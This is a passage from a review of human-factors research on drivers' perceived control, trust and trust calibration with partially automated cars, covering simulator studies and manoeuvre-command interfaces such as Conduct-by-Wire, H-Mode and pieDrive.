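Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, outside events. In a car, this is roughly what drivers report as perceived control. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured it in 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, who steered a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. In the first of four conditions, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the second, the computer chose the heading. In the third, it also set the heading, leaving them only to press the button, and in the fourth they just watched.

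As the computer did more of the work, participants' ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre fell at every step. An indirect measure, the perceived delay between an action and its effect, showed the same pattern. People perceive this delay as shorter when the action is voluntary, and participants gave longer estimates of the same delays at each step, except when the delay was under a second.

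The button-only condition closely resembles a driver-confirmed lane change. Participants felt less control in this condition than when they had chosen the heading, even though nothing happened until they pressed the button. The number of options also seems to matter. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people experience agency with machines, describes an experiment in which people felt the strongest agency when they had the most alternatives and the weakest when they had only one. A driver who picks from several manoeuvres should therefore feel more in control than one who can only accept a proposal.

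In the cockpit experiment, people's sense of control followed what they did, but in other experiments it has not. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people track a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly removed part of their error. People felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than under fully manual control. The feeling was not reliably different from the manual level when the computer removed 90%, and fell below it only at 95%. A small contribution was enough to sustain the feeling, at least for people who kept moving the joystick and didn't know about the help.

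Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, found something similar with 19 young men in a driving simulator. In each of 40 trials, another car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed. In half the trials, the simulator started braking after a tenth of a second, whereas a person needs roughly 0.7 seconds. Nobody had told the participants about this assistance. They rated their control over the car's speed about equally with and without it, above 5 on a seven-point scale, and thought they had driven better with it.

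This is the clearest case in a car of drivers' sense of control differing from their causal influence, but it is narrow. With only 19 participants, the study could have missed a real difference. The assistance lasted at most four seconds and did exactly what the participants were trying to do. An earlier review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019), describes a simulator experiment in which drivers felt less in control even though the automation steered only when the car was leaving the road. The review suggests that the drivers noticed the intervention.

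The review's explanation for both results is that people feel in control when events match what they intended, and that success at an intended goal can outweigh small surprises. A driver who presses one button to pass a truck and is soon in front of it might therefore feel fully in control. But the same review also reports that when operators of a remote-controlled construction machine had help that blended an ideal path with their own movements, their felt control stayed close to the manual level, and that it dropped sharply when the machine aimed for the goal instead. A high-level command is more like the second kind of help, so drivers may miss the moment-to-moment feedback even when the car does what they ordered.

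Wen, Kuroki and Asama nevertheless want designers to preserve drivers' feeling of control, because people attend more closely to things they control. If they are right, even an exaggerated feeling of control could make drivers better supervisors. But their driving evidence doesn't isolate the effect of this feeling. They cite slower emergency braking with cruise control, which they attribute to drivers not being ready to move and having to switch tasks. A direct test would vary how much control drivers feel without changing what they do, and measure how many failures they catch.

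### Meaningful human control

Feeling in control also doesn't reliably show whether anyone can answer for what the car does. Philosophers and engineers have proposed *meaningful human control* as a standard for judging whether someone can. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), which reports a steering experiment at Delft that included silent failures, sets out the standard's two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The *tracing* condition requires that responsibility for that behaviour be traceable to at least one person.

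*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) connects tracking to Michon's layers of driving. A driver may have reasons at each layer, and there are also moral reasons, such as obeying the law. The reasons of regulators and manufacturers can matter too. A car in Tesla's Mad Max profile may therefore track the reasons of a driver in a hurry but not those of the authority that set the speed limit.

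A driver can feel in control when the standard is not met. Suppose a cancel button isn't connected to anything, and the car happens to abandon an overtake just after the driver presses it. The driver may feel in control, but the car hasn't responded to the driver's reasons. The standard can also be met without the driver feeling in control. The hidden braking in the 2021 simulator experiment served the drivers' reasons, though they didn't know it existed.

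Real drivers may also feel safe in a car that doesn't track their reasons. Suryana and colleagues searched interviews with 99 users of an early version of Tesla's FSD for remarks about safety and trust. In 13 remarks, drivers described automatic lane changes as safe, but in four of those the car had not done what the driver wanted or expected. One driver felt safe about unwanted braking because they kept a foot near the accelerator and could override it quickly. The counts are small and concern perceived safety rather than perceived control.

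Tracing responsibility is harder with partial automation. The law makes a Level 2 driver responsible, but George and colleagues point out that the design can erode the attention and sense of agency that this responsibility requires. A confirmation button makes it easy to show who approved an overtake, but that approval doesn't show that the driver could have noticed, three seconds later, that the car had failed to detect a motorcycle.

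### What the arguments predict

Applied to cars, the arguments lead to different expectations for the three outcomes.

| Argument | Perceived control | Trust | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular decisions prevent passive watching | Higher | No clear direction | Better, because drivers notice more failures |
| Drivers delegate in the detail they want | Higher with more choice | Follows how well the car carries out orders | Better for what the driver specified, not for what was left unsaid |
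| The option to correct makes relying less risky | Higher | Higher, or unchanged while reliance rises | Worse if drivers overrate their ability to correct |
| Choosing does not require checking | Higher | May rise while nothing visibly goes wrong | No better for silent failures |
| Requests add work and suggest weakness | May rise, at the price of effort | Lower | Better only if the car asks where it performs worse |
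| Felt agency can part from influence | Higher when the car does what the driver wants | No direct prediction | No better |

The first column is nearly the same for every argument, so an experiment that finds only a stronger feeling of control supports nearly all of them. Measuring that feeling could still settle whether it depends most on the driver's involvement or on the car matching the driver's intentions. If involvement matters most, drivers should feel more in control of a car that asks before every overtake than of one that overtakes alone. If matching intentions matters most, drivers could feel more in control of a car that acts alone but always does what they want than of one that keeps proposing overtakes they would rather not make.

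In theory, high-level control could raise or lower trust, depending partly on whether the driver or the car initiates the interaction. Letting drivers give orders or override the car at will should raise trust or leave it unchanged, while frequent questions from the car may lower it. Researchers also need to measure reliance separately, since a driver who can correct the car may use it more without trusting it more.

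If making decisions improves drivers' judgement, their trust and reliance should become better calibrated, rising on the clear motorway and falling in the roadworks. If giving commands only reassures drivers, trust should rise in both. The hardest test is a silent failure halfway through an overtake that the driver ordered. Drivers whom the decision kept engaged should intervene sooner than drivers who did not make it, but those who checked only the plan should intervene no sooner.

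## How control, trust and calibration are measured

The theories disagree most about calibration, which is also the hardest of the three outcomes to measure. Researchers can ask drivers how much control they feel they have and how much they trust the car. To measure calibration, they must also know what the car can do and observe what the driver does when the car can't handle a situation.

### Asking drivers about trust

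Bonnie Muir applied ideas about trust between people to machines. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) had operators of a simulated process plant rate their trust in its automation. The operators used the automation more when they trusted it. FORRT, a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in 2021, and records it as failed because the data showed different patterns.

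*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30 ways of measuring trust. It describes Muir and Moray's measure as a 100-point trust rating plus a second question about how confident the person was in that rating. Many later researchers dropped the second question. Without it, a trust rating of 70 from a driver who has seen the car overtake twice looks the same as a 70 from one who has seen it overtake two hundred times, though the first driver has much less evidence for the rating.

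The most widely used published trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They collected 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and revised the list with help from seven graduate students of linguistics or English. Another 120 people rated how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. The two sets of ratings had correlations of about −0.95, so the researchers treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. Then 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs, and the researchers turned the resulting clusters into 12 statements. The cluster behind "The system is reliable" also included "friendship" and "love". People rate each statement, such as "I am wary of the system" or "The system is dependable", from 1 to 7.

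Jian and colleagues called their scale a proposal and recommended validating it by making a system worse and checking whether ratings and reliance fell together. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) noted that the original participants had judged words, and that it was unclear whether anyone had tested the final statements. Kohn and colleagues report evidence that the scale is biased towards positive answers and less sensitive than some other scales.

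The statement "I am familiar with the system" is a particular problem in studies of new controls, because it counts towards the trust score but drivers become familiar with any interface by using it. If a driver's answer to that statement rises from 3 to 6 and the other eleven answers stay the same, the average rises by a quarter of a point. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of having more control.

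Many researchers write their own questions instead, usually a single one about how much the person trusts the system. Kohn and colleagues found that these home-made measures were the most common kind. A single question is quick enough to repeat after every overtake, whereas rating twelve statements would interrupt the drive. But the answer doesn't show whether the driver trusts the car's steering, its judgement of gaps or its manufacturer, and results are hard to compare when studies word the question differently. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) advises using single questions only when there is no alternative.

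Researchers can also have drivers try several designs and rank them. Rankings reveal small preferences that ratings may miss, but they don't show how large the differences are, and a driver can rank one design first while distrusting all of them. Ratings and rankings can give different results, as they did in the simulator study by Du and colleagues.

These scores have no natural unit. An average of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any number of successful overtakes, so it can't show whether the driver trusts the car too much. *How Much Trust is Enough* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranges for interpreting another trust questionnaire and suggests that answers at the very top may indicate overtrust. But its data came from surveys about facial recognition and biometric payments, not cars.

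### Asking drivers about control

Participants in the experiments on sense of agency answered questions about something specific, such as their control over the car's speed. A more general statement, such as "I felt in control", is harder to interpret. A driver might agree because they chose the manoeuvre, because the car did what they wanted, or because they could have braked at any time. An overtake button mainly affects whether the driver chose the manoeuvre, while the brake pedal lets them brake with or without the button. Researchers would do better to ask about each reason separately.

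Walker and colleagues define *perceived behavioural control over automation* as the expectation that the system will operate the vehicle and that the driver can regain control if necessary or desired. They expect this kind of control to improve calibration. But the first half of the definition is very similar to trust. If a questionnaire followed the definition closely, drivers who trusted the car more would score higher on control partly because of the wording.

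Indirect measures, such as the delay estimates that Berberian and colleagues used, avoid the wording problem, but they are harder to apply to an overtake, which lasts many seconds and has no single moment at which the effect occurs.

### Watching what drivers do

Behaviour can show trust changing during a drive, without any questions. But other things affect the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Usual sign of higher trust | What else could explain it |
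|---|---|---|
| Glances at the road | Fewer glances | Tiredness, or an interesting message on the phone |
| Interventions | Fewer interventions | The driver is too busy, or dislikes switching to manual driving |
| Reaction time after a failure | Slower reaction | Hands far from the wheel, or slow reactions in general |
| Performance on a second task | Faster or better performance | An easy road, or more effort on the task |

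Drivers' glances are among the best-supported measures of trust. Walker and colleagues cite a study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between how much drivers said they trusted an automated car and how often they monitored it. At Level 2, however, drivers have to watch the road whether or not they trust the car, so a driver who looks away may trust it too much or may simply be neglecting the job.

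A fast reaction can suggest either high or low trust, depending on what the person is reacting to. According to Kohn and colleagues, quickly accepting a recommendation suggests trust, whereas responding quickly to a failure suggests that the person was on guard. A driver who trusts the car might therefore approve an overtake quickly but react slowly when it goes wrong. The evidence linking trust to reaction time is also mixed.

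When researchers give people a second task, they usually infer trust from how quickly people respond to it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes faster responses when people trust the automation. But the task can interfere with what the researchers want to measure, since a driver who is reading can't observe how the car handles a merge. Walker and colleagues suggest that such tasks may hinder calibration for this reason.

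High-level commands make drivers' behaviour harder to interpret as a measure of trust. A driver with an overtake button looks in the mirror to decide whether to press it, and those glances are not signs of distrust. A driver may also cancel an overtake because an exit is coming up, while believing the car would have completed it safely. To compare cars with and without the button, researchers need to separate glances and interventions that are part of choosing a manoeuvre from those that check or correct the car.

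*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, a study of brain responses, points out that people can also rely on a system without considering it trustworthy. This may not matter for safety, because the car behaves the same either way, but it matters for a claim that letting drivers give commands raises trust, because greater reliance alone would not show greater trust.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

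Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish three aspects of how well trust fits a machine. *Calibration*, in their narrow sense, is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's capability. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function (functional specificity) or moment (temporal specificity).

The car in the earlier example manages nine in ten overtakes on open motorways but only four in ten in roadworks. If a driver meets both conditions equally often and expects 6.5 successes in ten everywhere, their trust is right on average but has no resolution. They are too cautious on the motorway and too trusting in the roadworks. A driver with good functional specificity might trust the car to stay in its lane but not to overtake. One with good temporal specificity would trust it less while low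 sun dazzled the camera and trust it again afterwards.

To assess resolution and specificity, researchers need measurements from situations where the car's ability differs, so a single questionnaire at the end of a drive isn't enough.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a car can handle 90 of 100 situations. Its manufacturer adds a new command interface, and researchers record when one driver relies on the car before and after the change.

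| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the car where it copes (90 situations) | 72 | 86 |
| Takes over needlessly | 18 | 4 |
| Relies on the car where it fails (10 situations) | 4 | 9 |
| Takes over when necessary | 6 | 1 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 78 | 87 |
| Gap between the two reliance rates | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| d-prime | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Reliance rises from 76 situations to 95, and scores on a trust questionnaire might well rise too. But the driver used to rely on the car in 80% of the good situations and 40% of the bad ones, and now relies on it in about 96% and 90%, treating the two kinds of situation almost alike.

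Part of the gap would have shrunk even if the driver's judgement had stayed the same, because two rates that both approach 100% must come closer together. *D-prime*, written *d′*, is a way of separating judgement from willingness to rely. It assumes that each situation gives the driver an impression of how well the car will cope. These impressions vary along a bell curve, with one curve for good situations and another, equally wide but centred lower, for bad ones. The driver relies on the car whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. It is zero if the driver can't tell the situations apart. The formula is

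*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the reliance rate in good situations, *F* is the rate in bad ones, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Before the change, *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. Afterwards it is 1.70 − 1.28, or about 0.4. If the driver had only lowered the threshold, *d′* would have stayed at 1.1 and the driver would have relied on the car in about seven of the ten bad situations. The driver actually relied on it in nine.

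The number of correct decisions rises from 78 to 87, which suggests the opposite. This is because the car usually handles the situation itself, so a driver who always relied on it would be right 90 times without using any judgement. The new interface prevents 14 needless takeovers but leaves five more failures uncaught. It therefore does harm overall if an uncaught failure is more than about three times as bad as a needless takeover, as it usually would be on a motorway.

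The example also shows how sensitive such estimates are to a few situations. If the driver had relied on the car in seven of the bad situations after the change instead of nine, *d′* would have been about 1.2, slightly better than before. So a difference of two situations out of a hundred determines whether the interface seems to damage the driver's judgement. If the car never failed during the study, *F* could not be calculated, and a driver with excellent judgement would look the same as one who trusted the car blindly. Researchers therefore need a fair number of failures to test calibration well.

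Researchers also need to know what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. This is easy in a simulator, because the experimenters decide in advance where the car will fail. On a real road, a driver who brakes for a motorcycle may never learn whether the car had detected it. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue more generally in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration presupposes a known right answer and a fixed goal. The question of whether the car can overtake safely meets these conditions fairly well, but whether overtaking is worthwhile depends on what the driver wants. Researchers should therefore not count a driver's refusal to overtake as poor calibration just because the car could have done it.

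### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 university students videos of a simulated Level 3 car. Each student completed three sessions of 30 videos. In the first ten videos of each session, the car always succeeded for half the students and always failed for the others. In the remaining 20, it failed once, four times or six times, giving accuracies of 95%, 80% and 70%. Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. After seeing what happened, they could change their answer, and they then rated six statements about trust in that situation.

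The students' ratings followed the car's accuracy, whichever kind of video they had seen first. Their first decisions matched the outcome more often if they had started with ten successes, but the car's accuracy made no reliable difference to how often those decisions matched.

In the study by Ayoub and colleagues, students rated their trust after seeing how each situation ended, and their ratings dropped after a failure and recovered after the next success. A session with six failures therefore contained more low ratings than a session with one. Its average would have been lower even if the students had learned nothing that helped them predict the next failure. The timing of the ratings thus suggests a simpler explanation than the paper's conclusion that the students quickly calibrated their stated trust.

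The students' decisions also reflect more than their reliance on the car. Ayoub and colleagues counted how often a student's first decision matched what the car then did, so a student who never took over would have scored 95%, 80% and 70% in the three sessions. The scores did not fall like this, so the students did not rely on the car every time. The weather may have helped them predict failures, since every failure but only three of the successful scenarios happened in bad weather. The students had no steering wheel and faced no risk of a crash, so the results show what they said they would do.

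In the second study, *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) analysed videos of 25 drivers in eight near-collisions in a driving simulator. The simulator behaved identically for everyone, but the experimenters told one group that they had to supervise the system, as at Level 2, and the other that it would handle all the driving unless it asked for help, as at Level 3. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands at rest) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel) and took higher scores as a sign of lower trust.

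The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, a clear difference. Their questionnaire answers did not differ reliably, averaging 3.56 and 3.70 on Jian's scale. Petkac and colleagues suggest that questionnaires may miss aspects of trust that behaviour reveals, perhaps because drivers' memories fade before they answer.

The instructions explain the difference in hand position more directly. The experimenters had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel and had given the other group no such instruction, so hand position may have reflected obedience to the instructions more than trust. Within the Level 3 group, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, which is the opposite of what the measure assumes. That group included only about half of the 25 participants, however, so the result could easily be chance. The similar questionnaire scores may be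 the more sensible result, since both groups had experienced the same car.

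## Experiments in which the driver chooses the manoeuvre

Two German research programmes went much further than an overtake button and designed whole cars that the driver controls by ordering manoeuvres. Their experiments mostly tested whether people could give these orders without looking away from the road, and whether they would want to give them. Another German group later measured how much control drivers felt they had when they started manoeuvres with a joystick.

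### Commands and reins

Engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt proposed *Conduct-by-Wire* in the mid-2000s because cars were gaining more and more separate assistance systems. Each system had its own display and controls, and the driver had to keep track of what each one was doing and where it stopped working. *Entwicklung und Evaluation eines Interaktionskonzepts zur manöverbasierten Führung von Fahrzeugen* (Franz, 2014), a doctoral thesis from the project, describes how the driver instead gives manoeuvre commands to a single system, which steers, brakes and accelerates. In Michon's terms, the driver's work moves from the operational to the tactical level.

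To find out which commands drivers need, the Darmstadt researchers showed people videos of traffic filmed from the driver's seat and asked them to name the driver's decisions. The resulting commands were to go straight on, change lanes to the left or right, and turn left or right. People expected the car to follow the road, brake, stop and set off again without an order. The driver can also adjust the desired speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead (from 1 to 2.5 seconds) and the car's position in its lane. There is no command for overtaking, so passing a truck takes two lane-change commands.

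The driver and the car both watch the traffic. The car makes the decisions that follow fixed rules, such as who has right of way, and the driver makes the others. The driver must also monitor how the car carries out each manoeuvre and step in if it makes a mistake, much like a Level 2 driver today. The system switches off if the driver steers or brakes.

*H-Mode* grew out of a 2003 NASA report that compared an automated vehicle to a horse. A rider can hold the reins tightly to guide the horse closely, or loosen them and leave more to it. *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers translated "tight rein", "loose rein" and "secured rein" into assisted, partially automated and highly automated driving. Riders also give brief signals, for instance through the stirrups,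 to start or stop a longer sequence of movements. Similarly, a driver can start a manoeuvre with a short push or twist of the steering wheel.

The two designs differ in how a driver can intervene during a manoeuvre. In a Conduct-by-Wire car, turning the wheel halfway through a lane change ends the automation. In the horse-inspired design, the driver can feel the manoeuvre through the wheel, influence it as it happens, or cancel it with a gesture in the opposite direction. Drivers of the Dutch version of Tesla's FSD cannot cancel a manoeuvre this way.

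### One lane change, from order to completion

The designers at Darmstadt planned each command in detail. Kauer, Schreiber and Bruder (2010) used flowcharts in *How to conduct a car?* to work out how the car should behave and what it should display during a "lane change right". A later interface, *pieDrive*, has a touchpad in the driver's armrest and a head-up display that projects information into the driver's view of the road. A driver stuck behind a truck could use pieDrive to change to the left lane.

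1. The car uses lane markings and road signs to work out which manoeuvres are possible, and displays them as slices of a semicircle. The slice for a left lane change is on the left.
2. The driver puts a finger anywhere on the touchpad, and the centre of the semicircle turns bright green.
3. The driver slides the finger towards the left slice. The slice lights up, and a dashed line on the road shows the path the car would take.
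4. The driver lifts the finger to give the order. Sliding it back to where it started and lifting it there cancels the order.
5. The car checks the left lane and moves over if there is room.
6. If another vehicle is in the way, the car stays behind the truck and keeps checking for ten seconds. A red line covers the lane marking and begins to blink after seven seconds. If no gap appears in time, the car drops the order.
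7. Once it is in the left lane, the car goes back to following the road.

The driver decides whether to change lanes, and the car decides when, or refuses if the lane is not clear. The car has ten seconds to carry out the order, because the designers assumed that drivers could keep it in mind for that long. But if the driver last checked the mirror before giving the order, that check may be nine seconds old when the car pulls out. It will not have shown a motorcycle that has arrived since, and the sensors may miss it too.

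An early version of the interface did not show that the car was waiting for a gap, and participants in the simulator misunderstood which manoeuvre was active. Franz therefore added the red line.

### Who would use it, and when

To study acceptance, the Darmstadt group had 41 people drive a 120-kilometre stretch of motorway in a simulator, both with Conduct-by-Wire and with ordinary controls. The participants changed lanes 2,636 times with commands, about 14% less often than by hand (3,068 times). They rated the two about equally usable, at 75 and 70 points out of 100. Most found Conduct-by-Wire easy to use and liked the idea, but some said they would use it only to a limited extent or never.

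The researchers suspected that these participants had no concrete occasion in mind, so they asked two focus groups totalling 20 people when they would use such a car. People mentioned routine trips such as commuting, and times when they would be tired or distracted, such as a long business trip, the drive to a holiday or the way home from a party at night. An online survey of 118 people produced similar answers. *User acceptance of cooperative maneuverbased driving*, which summarises the three studies, reports that almost all participants would use the system for routine trips, but some drivers would not use such a highly automated car at all.

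People's wish to use the system when tired is worrying because the car depends on its driver to catch mistakes. This doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted the car too much, since a tired driver may just want to do less. But if they did use it on the way home from a party, they would be relying on it most when they were least able to supervise it, even if they understood its limits well.

### Keeping the driver's eyes on the road

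The first Conduct-by-Wire interface was a touch screen in the middle of the steering wheel. Drivers had to look down to see which manoeuvres were available and to find the right button. Franz therefore showed the available manoeuvres on the head-up display and tried two ways of giving commands on a touchpad in the armrest. With gestures, the driver draws the shape of the manoeuvre, such as an S-shaped curve for a lane change. With pieDrive, the driver only has to slide a finger in the right direction.

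Two simulator experiments compared these interfaces on an 18-kilometre stretch of motorway. Franz had usable eye-tracking data from 15 of the 29 participants in the test of the 2011 design and from 22 of the 50 in the test that included pieDrive.

| Interface | Share of gaze on the device | Commands recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Touch screen, 29 people | 7.4% | 100% |
| Gestures, 29 people | 0.3% | 73% |
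| Touch screen, 50 people | 10.5% | 100% |
| Gestures, 50 people | 0.8% | 75% |
| pieDrive, 50 people | 0.5% | 78% |

The touch screen never misread a command, but drivers looked at it for far too long. Franz had set a limit of 1.5 seconds for a single glance at the device, and every driver with usable data exceeded it with the touch screen. The longest glance lasted 14 seconds in the smaller experiment and 26 seconds in the larger one. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 400 metres in 14 seconds.

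The touchpads largely solved this problem, but they missed about a quarter of gesture commands and a fifth of pieDrive commands. Participants still liked pieDrive best, rating it 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for the touch screen and 5.9 for gestures. Franz also considered where drivers looked more important than how often the device missed a command, because drivers might have to take the wheel at any moment, while a missed command did not cause a dangerous situation in the simulator.

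Better software then eliminated the recognition errors. In a third experiment, 20 people followed signs to a destination, using pieDrive and ordinary controls in four weekly sessions. The routes included towns, country roads and the motorway. On the drives that Franz compared, participants went the wrong way at 55 junctions with pieDrive and at 5 with ordinary controls.

At 47 of those 55 junctions, the driver had given no command. The car then followed its own rules, for example by staying on the priority road when the signs pointed elsewhere. A driver who gives manoeuvre commands therefore also has to know what the car will do without one. People learned this fairly quickly, and the average number of wrong turnings per person fell from 2 on the first pieDrive trip to 0.2 on the last. However, they had no practice drive beforehand and may have remembered the junctions, since they drove the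 same short route each time.

By the last trip, drivers spent reliably less time looking at the road or the head-up display with pieDrive (88%) than with ordinary controls (96%). On the first trip, the figures were 93% and 95%, which was not a reliable difference. Between the first and last trips, the share of time that drivers using pieDrive spent looking at the surroundings rose from 4.3% to 9.1%. Franz suggests that some drivers may have been withdrawing from the task of driving, but considers the question open. Only 14 people had usable eye-tracking data, and only some of them showed the shift. Drivers also spent more time looking in the mirrors with pieDrive on both trips, as good supervisors should.

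These results bear on the theory that making regular decisions stops drivers from becoming passive watchers. Choosing manoeuvres evidently did not keep everyone's eyes on the road as well as manual driving did. But the experiment did not include a car that made all the decisions itself. Drivers might have looked away much more in such a car, in which case choosing manoeuvres would have helped.

### Gestures on the wheel, and speech

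Herzberger and colleagues tested commands given through the steering wheel with 26 people in a simulator. Participants gave orders either by pushing and twisting the wheel or by swiping a finger along its touch-sensitive rim. They tried both methods in a Level 2 car and in a car at Level 3 or 4, and also drove manually. Each person first tried every method without an explanation, so the researchers could see how easy the methods were to guess.

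With every method, the participants and the car dealt correctly with more than three quarters of the situations. Most problems occurred at Level 2, where the driver had to keep at least one hand on the wheel while also using it to give commands. When a hand was only holding the wheel, the software sometimes read it as part of a two-handed swipe. If a driver twisted the wheel too gently for the car to recognise a command, the car still responded to the steering and drifted slowly into the next lane. The driver was then changing lanes by hand, possibly believing that the car was doing it.

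That mistake matters for supervision, because a driver who thinks the car has accepted an order may also think it has checked the lane. A separate device like the pieDrive touchpad avoids the ambiguity but lacks the physical feedback that H-Mode's designers wanted. Participants preferred pushing and twisting to swiping. They also liked Level 2 less than manual driving or higher levels of automation, and rated pushing and twisting at Level 3 or 4 above manual driving.

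Speech would leave the driver's hands free, but Franz rejected it because drivers should be able to talk to their passengers and because speech recognition at the time struggled with background noise and other voices. The second objection is weaker now that Li Auto's cars accept spoken commands for manoeuvres, but the first still applies when the driver has passengers.

The best way of giving commands may also depend on what else the person is doing. *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars* (Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass, 2019) is a short paper that sets out research questions and contains no experiment. It discusses cars that need no human backup, whose passengers might be reading and might not even face forward, and proposes that they give commands by speech or mid-air gestures. It also explains that passengers might give commands even when the car drives perfectly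 well, for example to pass a truck that blocks the view or to leave the motorway for a meal. The car can't work out such wishes from the traffic, however good its sensors are.

### Choosing how the car drives

A lane-change command doesn't specify how close the car gets to a truck ahead before pulling out or how sharply it moves over. Drivers can influence this by choosing a driving style, as Tesla drivers do with speed profiles. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) asked whether people want an automated car to drive the way they do.

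Fourteen people first drove manually along a motorway in a simulator. They then rode along a motorway in automated mode and adjusted the car's style on a screen until they found it comfortable and acceptable. They could change, for instance, the gap at which the car began to overtake, how hard it moved sideways, and how far ahead of the other vehicle it had to be before moving back. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, and stayed closer to the middle of its lane. This was true even for people who had driven aggressively.

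Shah and colleagues conclude that people want comfort and a feeling of safety from an automated car more than a copy of their own driving. This conclusion is plausible for speed and following distance but less convincing for smoothness and lane position. Software usually holds a lane more steadily than a person, and none of the settings they describe controlled the car's position in its lane. Some of the difference between people's own driving and the automated driving therefore probably reflects how the simulator's automation drove rather than what passengers chose.

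It is also unclear whether passengers who choose a calm setting distrust the car. They may choose a large gap because they doubt the car will brake in time, or because they find sudden braking unpleasant even when it is safe. Shah and colleagues leave measuring trust to future work, so their participants' choices can't show whether being able to set the driving style made anyone trust the car more.

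### How much control a joystick gives

*Adjustable Automation and Manoeuvre Control in Automated Driving* (Siebert, Radtke and colleagues, 2019) compared perceived control in manual driving, manoeuvre control and full automation. The 42 participants, recruited on the campus of Leuphana University in Lüneburg, were mostly inexperienced drivers. Their average age was 22, and fewer than a third owned a car. Each participant completed all three conditions in a stationary simulator, and the researchers varied the order.

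The simulated roads ran through towns and countryside and along motorways. Recorded messages announced 12 manoeuvres along the way, seven lane changes and five overtakes. In the manual condition, participants carried out each manoeuvre with the wheel and pedals. In the manoeuvre-control condition, they moved a joystick mounted between the seats and the car did the rest. Under full automation, they heard the message and watched the car perform the manoeuvre.

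In the study by Siebert and colleagues, moving the joystick in any direction and letting it return to the centre made the car perform the manoeuvre planned for that point. Participants believed that the joystick recognised different movements for different manoeuvres, because the researchers had told them so. If a participant had pushed it right when a move to the left was planned, the car would still have moved left. No participant left the joystick alone, which would have prevented the manoeuvre.

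After each condition, the participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Manual driving | Manoeuvre control | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was always in control of the situation." | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| "I felt that I could always intervene in time." | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| "If an accident happens I am responsible." | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

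Perceived control with the joystick was exactly halfway between the other two conditions, and all three differed reliably. Participants felt much more in control with the joystick than with full automation, but their average rating of 2.50 was below the middle of the scale, so they leaned towards disagreeing that they had been in control.

The joystick had much less effect on the feeling of being able to intervene. The difference between 2.29 and 1.76 was not statistically reliable, but it was close enough (*p* = 0.069) that a larger experiment might well find a modest effect. Felt responsibility was reliably higher with the joystick than under full automation, and did not differ reliably between the joystick and manual driving.

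Siebert and colleagues regard this combination as good news, because the participants apparently did not mistake the joystick for a way of intervening in an emergency. It can also be read as a concern, because people who had only started the manoeuvres accepted nearly as much responsibility for an accident as when they drove by hand, while doubting that they could step in in time. For a Level 2 driver, this sense of responsibility would be legally correct, but it would not help much without the ability to act on it. Participants in a simulator also face no real consequences for accepting responsibility.

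The experiment also offers evidence on whether drivers feel in control because they are involved or because the car does what they intend. The car performed the same 12 manoeuvres with the joystick as under full automation, and participants knew in both conditions what was coming, so neither the car's behaviour nor the advance information can easily explain the difference in perceived control. Moving the joystick seems to have mattered in itself, even though its direction had no effect on the manoeuvre. This fits the cockpit experiment by Berberian and colleagues, in which people's sense of control fell as the computer took over more of the steps.

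Another difference between the conditions complicates this explanation. In the joystick and manual conditions, participants also went through six situations in which they set their distance to the car in front. Here the direction in which they moved the joystick did matter, changing the gap by a tenth of a second at a time. Siebert and colleagues left these situations out of the full automation condition because they couldn't know which gap each person would find comfortable. Participants rated each condition as a whole, so some of the extra control they felt may have come from setting the gap rather than from starting manoeuvres.

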